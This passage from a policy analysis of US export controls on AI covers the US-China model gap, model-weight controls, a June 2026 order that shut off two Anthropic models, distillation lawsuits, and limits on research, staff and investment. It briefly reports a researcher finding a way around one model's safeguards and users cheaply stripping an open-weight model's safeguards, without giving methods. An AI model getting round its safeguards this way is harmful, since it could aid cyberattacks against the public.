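Both American and Chinese developers have unreleased models, so whether the real gap is larger or smaller than the public one depends on which side waits longer to release them. scaling01 thinks American developers wait longer, because they test more thoroughly for safety and face more legal uncertainty over releasing models that can help with hacking or weapons. That would make the real gap larger, by perhaps a month for safety testing alone. If the Chinese government starts holding back its companies' best models, as officials discussed in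 July, public comparisons could instead exaggerate the American lead.

### What the gap says about controls

A week before Kimi K3 came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The model's success led many people to ask whether export controls worked at all. But a gap of a few months could mean either that the controls failed to slow Chinese developers or that the controls kept those developers from taking the lead. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how large the gap would have been without the controls.

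It would help to know how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, including whether it used the Nvidia chips in Thailand that Michael Kratsios mentioned. A Chinese model of the same quality trained entirely on Chinese chips would be much stronger evidence that the controls had failed. It would also help to know how much K3 gained from American models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't think distillation could explain K3's performance.

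Companies with plenty of chips can fall behind too, so it would be wrong to blame the whole Chinese lag on the chip controls. Meta can buy all the chips it can afford, but its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on the ECI, a level that other American companies had reached two months earlier. Google has far more chips than the Chinese developers, but it was behind their best models on the Artificial Analysis index in July. Kimi K3's lag was two or three months longer than Meta's. The controls might explain part of that difference, but a comparison of two models with uncertain scores can't establish that.

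The November 2026 rule on rented compute offers a better test. If a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back, those that relied most on data centres abroad should fall further behind over the next year than those that train mainly in China. American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time, so the most useful cases will be developers that lost one kind of access and kept the other. Researchers would need to compare the same developers on the same tests, some of them unpublished, before and after the rule, and to measure how much compute each lost.

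## What the law can and cannot restrict

Congress and the Commerce Department designed US export law for things that cross a border. It works fairly well for a file of model weights, but badly for an answer to a customer's prompt or the experience of an engineer who changes jobs.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a covered item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list showing which items need a licence for which countries. A company can usually send an unlisted item to a customer in China without a licence, unless the customer is on the Entity List or the item is for a restricted use such as military intelligence.

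### Model weights

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). BIS also told American cloud providers to be wary when a foreign company's US subsidiary asked them to train an advanced model and hand over the weights.

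Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it never enforced. The entry for weights stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026.

Even if BIS had enforced the entry, it would not have covered some of today's best models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Any fixed threshold has this problem because training methods keep improving. If improvements cut the compute needed sixfold each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ by December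 2026.

BIS kept some parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the ones Morrison Foerster lists concern chips. The government still has its more general powers over weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. BIS can therefore probably still require a licence to send weights to a company on the Entity List or to Chinese military intelligence, and it can send a developer an "is informed" letter. But there is no longer a general rule requiring an American developer to get a licence before sending its weights to a civilian company in China.

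Frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to keep their best weights to themselves, which makes this gap less important. Weights are more likely to reach China through theft or publication. Export law adds little to the laws against theft, because someone stealing weights would ignore a licence requirement.

The EAR does not cover published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. US law has even less control over weights that a Chinese company publishes. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Users can remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.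 The US government can ban such a model from its own computers, but it can't stop a criminal in another country from downloading it.

To stop an American developer from publishing weights, the government would have to act before publication, which might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. An article in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech". If courts accepted that view, they would apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test.

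*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. It still treats a ban on releasing open models as a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it happens, which courts rarely allow. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

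### The order that shut down two models

In June 2026 the US government tried for the first time to control access to a running model. Anthropic had recently released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 went to fewer customers with some of those safeguards removed.

A researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers of compute.

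The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no quick way to separate its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

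Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the power to stop exports that might help military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter applied to every foreign person, including individuals and companies in countries such as Canada and Japan. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict chip exports to particular customers in China, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

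On 26 June a second letter let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said the partners included American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable after 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

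Even if Anthropic could have checked its customers' nationalities, many customers would have struggled to comply. Suppose an American retailer's help desk runs on Claude and automatically switches to the newest model. An employee on a work visa or a shopper in Mexico asking about a refund could then use Fable without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig therefore advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to find every tool and automated agent that might send requests to the restricted models.

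### Is answering a prompt an export?

The order treated letting a foreigner use a company's model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this. Under the deemed-export rule, a company exports to a foreigner inside the United States only when there is a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release.

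In advisory opinions, BIS also applied its view of rented computing power to software, concluding that remote use is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

The government's best reply may be that access allows distillation. If a customer can reproduce much of what a model can do by asking it enough questions, then giving access is close to giving away the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and then convert it into object code, which computers run. An engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. So the possibility of laborious copying doesn't seem enough to make something a release.

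The comparison is weaker for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country does count as an export. But a customer in Paris doesn't receive the model in any form, so the government would still have to explain what was exported.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. The EAR control some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use them. If Fable gave a foreign user a working attack program, that answer might be an export even if access to Fable was not. This theory would justify blocking certain answers, which Anthropic's safeguards are already designed to do. It would justify blocking all foreign users only if the safeguards were unreliable, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they were. The letter did not specify which controlled items the models could help develop.

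Members of Congress have repeatedly acted as if BIS lacks this power. In 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 3 for a bill to give BIS authority over AI systems. Its sponsor, Michael McCaul, said BIS "lacks the clear legal authority" to control their export, as Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee* reported. That bill never became law, and the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, was still pending in late June. This history doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt, but it makes the department's position harder to defend.

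The president could try economic sanctions instead. The Treasury already forbids Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. However, the law behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers might qualify.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Without a ruling, the department could send a similar letter to another developer, and nobody would know in advance whether it was lawful. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres mostly does not raise this question, because it restricts the chips those centres receive.

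### Lawsuits and sanctions against distillation

An American company that catches a competitor in China distilling its model can try several kinds of lawsuit, but all of them have weaknesses.

Breach of contract is the simplest claim for a developer to bring, because its terms of service already restrict distillation. But the developer has to identify who was behind thousands of false accounts, prove how much money the copying cost it, and then collect damages, though Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments.

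Copyright offers less protection, because US law covers only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about an AI-generated picture. Most chatbot answers therefore probably have no copyright, and OpenAI's terms give its customers any rights that do exist.

Trade-secret law is more promising. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but it expressly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. Distillation looks a lot like reverse engineering. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

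A distiller with 25,000 false accounts is in a similar position. But the copier reconstructed the insurance company's existing secret database, whereas a language model writes each answer when a customer asks. A developer would have a stronger case if the distiller had extracted reasoning that the developer normally hides from users.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database. A customer who only breaks a model's terms of use probably hasn't broken it either. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban has a weaker defence.

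Because private lawsuits are uncertain, some members of Congress want the government to punish distillers directly. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

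The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The White House published a memo on distillation the day after the committee's vote, but a memo cannot make distillation illegal.

The government could also use the Entity List without waiting for Congress. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October. A listing might not stop distillation. Z.ai was already on the list when, according to Anthropic, it collected millions of exchanges with Claude in the summer of 2026. The list restricts exports to a company, so it doesn't cover answering prompts if that isn't an export. A listing would do more to limit a distiller's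 access to American chips.

Full financial sanctions would go further, since they forbid Americans from doing almost any business with the target. They might be practical against a small laboratory. But Alibaba runs an enormous shopping and cloud business as well as developing AI, so sanctioning it would disrupt a lot of ordinary trade.

### Research and free speech

Besides published information, the EAR exclude "fundamental research", which is research whose results the researchers intend to publish and are free to share. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford can therefore work on a new reinforcement learning method without a licence. Research that Anthropic or OpenAI plans to keep secret does not qualify.

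The government could in principle control that secret research, but the control list has no entry for methods of training a language model. BIS could add one, but it would have to describe the controlled methods precisely enough for companies to recognise them, and a new method can become public within months. Chinese developers would also learn from a detailed description which methods the US government thought most valuable.

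If the government tried to stop people from publishing such methods, it would face the same free-speech problem it faced with encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code can be protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

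The 1999 ruling is not a binding precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. The ruling also concerned code that people can read, which is closer to a training method than to a file of weights. Another appeals court did hold in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

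The closest precedent for government control over ideas is nuclear weapons law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the Act to block a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. Mark and Scher think classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". Many more people also work on AI than ever worked on hydrogen bombs.

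The First Amendment limits only the government, so OpenAI can decide not to publish a method and require its employees to keep it confidential without raising a constitutional question. Most of the secrecy today comes from such private decisions. The government can encourage this secrecy, for instance by making good security a condition of contracts, with much less legal risk than if it tried to ban publication.

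### Foreign staff and engineers who leave

The deemed-export rule can cover know-how, because explaining a method to a foreign colleague can be a release of technology. The company needs a licence only if it would also need one to send the same information to that colleague's country. Because the control list has no entry for training methods, a laboratory in San Francisco can normally discuss its methods with a Chinese engineer without a licence from BIS.

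If BIS created such an entry, the rule would go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer born in Beijing who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian, while one who had kept Chinese citizenship and was waiting for a US green card would count as Chinese, even if both had the same family ties and plans. The rule would delay or exclude many people who would never help a Chinese company and miss some who might.

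The June 2026 order briefly subjected laboratories to a much wider rule, covering every foreign employee without permanent residence. Rozenshtein warned that locking out foreign staff could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos.

Trade-secret law protects a company's specific secrets but not the general skill of an engineer who leaves. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court limit what a departing employee may do in a new job, but only on evidence of a threatened theft and not merely because of what the person knows. The line between a secret and a skill is often unclear. The use of a learning rate of 0.0003 for a particular model is a secret, but any competent engineer learns to lower the learning rate if the loss becomes unstable.

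The government can sometimes restrict skills too, as it has with chip engineers. In October 2022 BIS required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips at factories in China, even if no American product was involved. No equivalent general rule covers people who help Chinese companies train models. The government could try to create one, but it would not apply to Chinese citizens who went home, the people most likely to take jobs at Chinese laboratories.

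### Limits on investment

American investors can pass on know-how as well as money, because they often advise the companies they back and introduce them to engineers and customers. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have banned some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. The rules are based partly on compute. They ban investments in a company developing a model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and require investors to report those involving more than 10²³. For some uses, such as military systems, the limits are lower or investment is banned regardless of compute.

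Kimi K2 Thinking, trained with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, came close to the American frontier in late 2025. If compute were the only test, an American could still have invested in Moonshot, its developer, after filing a report. Kimi K3 is much larger and may be above the compute limit at which such investment is banned.

The rules also generally exempt publicly traded shares, as long as the investor gets no special rights. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The exemption makes some sense if the aim is to stop know-how from spreading, since someone who buys a few shares gives the company no advice, but less if the aim is to keep American money from paying for Chinese chips. Congress expanded the programme in December 2025 and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write new rules.

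Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a much more complete separation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports and exports of AI technology between the two countries, joint research with many Chinese institutions, and American investment in Chinese AI. People who broke the export and import bans could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law.

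Hawley's bill would close many of the gaps described above, but it has serious drawbacks. Its ban on importing Chinese AI technology could make it a crime to download an open-weight model that American companies use every day. It could also discourage American researchers from building on the methods that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories publish, which is one of the main benefits of Chinese openness. If the ban covered published papers, it would face the same free-speech objections as a ban on publishing American ones.

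### What one letter can do

The concentration of the industry makes up for some of these weaknesses in the law. The US government could cover most American frontier AI development with a handful of letters instead of a rule for thousands of companies. Even an informal request may be enough. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another developer limited its newest models to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to. A company that complies with a request has nothing to challenge in court, so the government can informally restrict more than it has the legal authority to restrict.

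But because of the same concentration, the June order cut off every legitimate Fable customer in the world for 18 days. Chinese developers probably lost little, because Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Among them, the order mainly cut off those using false accounts and resellers. Letters also work much better for restricting access to running models than for restricting know-how, which thousands of employees, former employees and suppliers already share.

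A general rule could avoid some of this. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models with specific dangerous abilities in a temporary category on the control list, so that every developer would know the limit. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a licensing system with clear standards and a defined process. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for giving the government power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

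If the aim is to restrict Chinese developers, the rule could also follow the November data-centre rule and apply to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. A US developer would then have to find out who owns each business customer, which Anthropic already tries to do, but would not need to check every user's passport. The rule would not affect most allies. False accounts would still make it easy to evade, and unless Congress passes something like the Remote Access Security Act, a court might decide that BIS had no power to make it.
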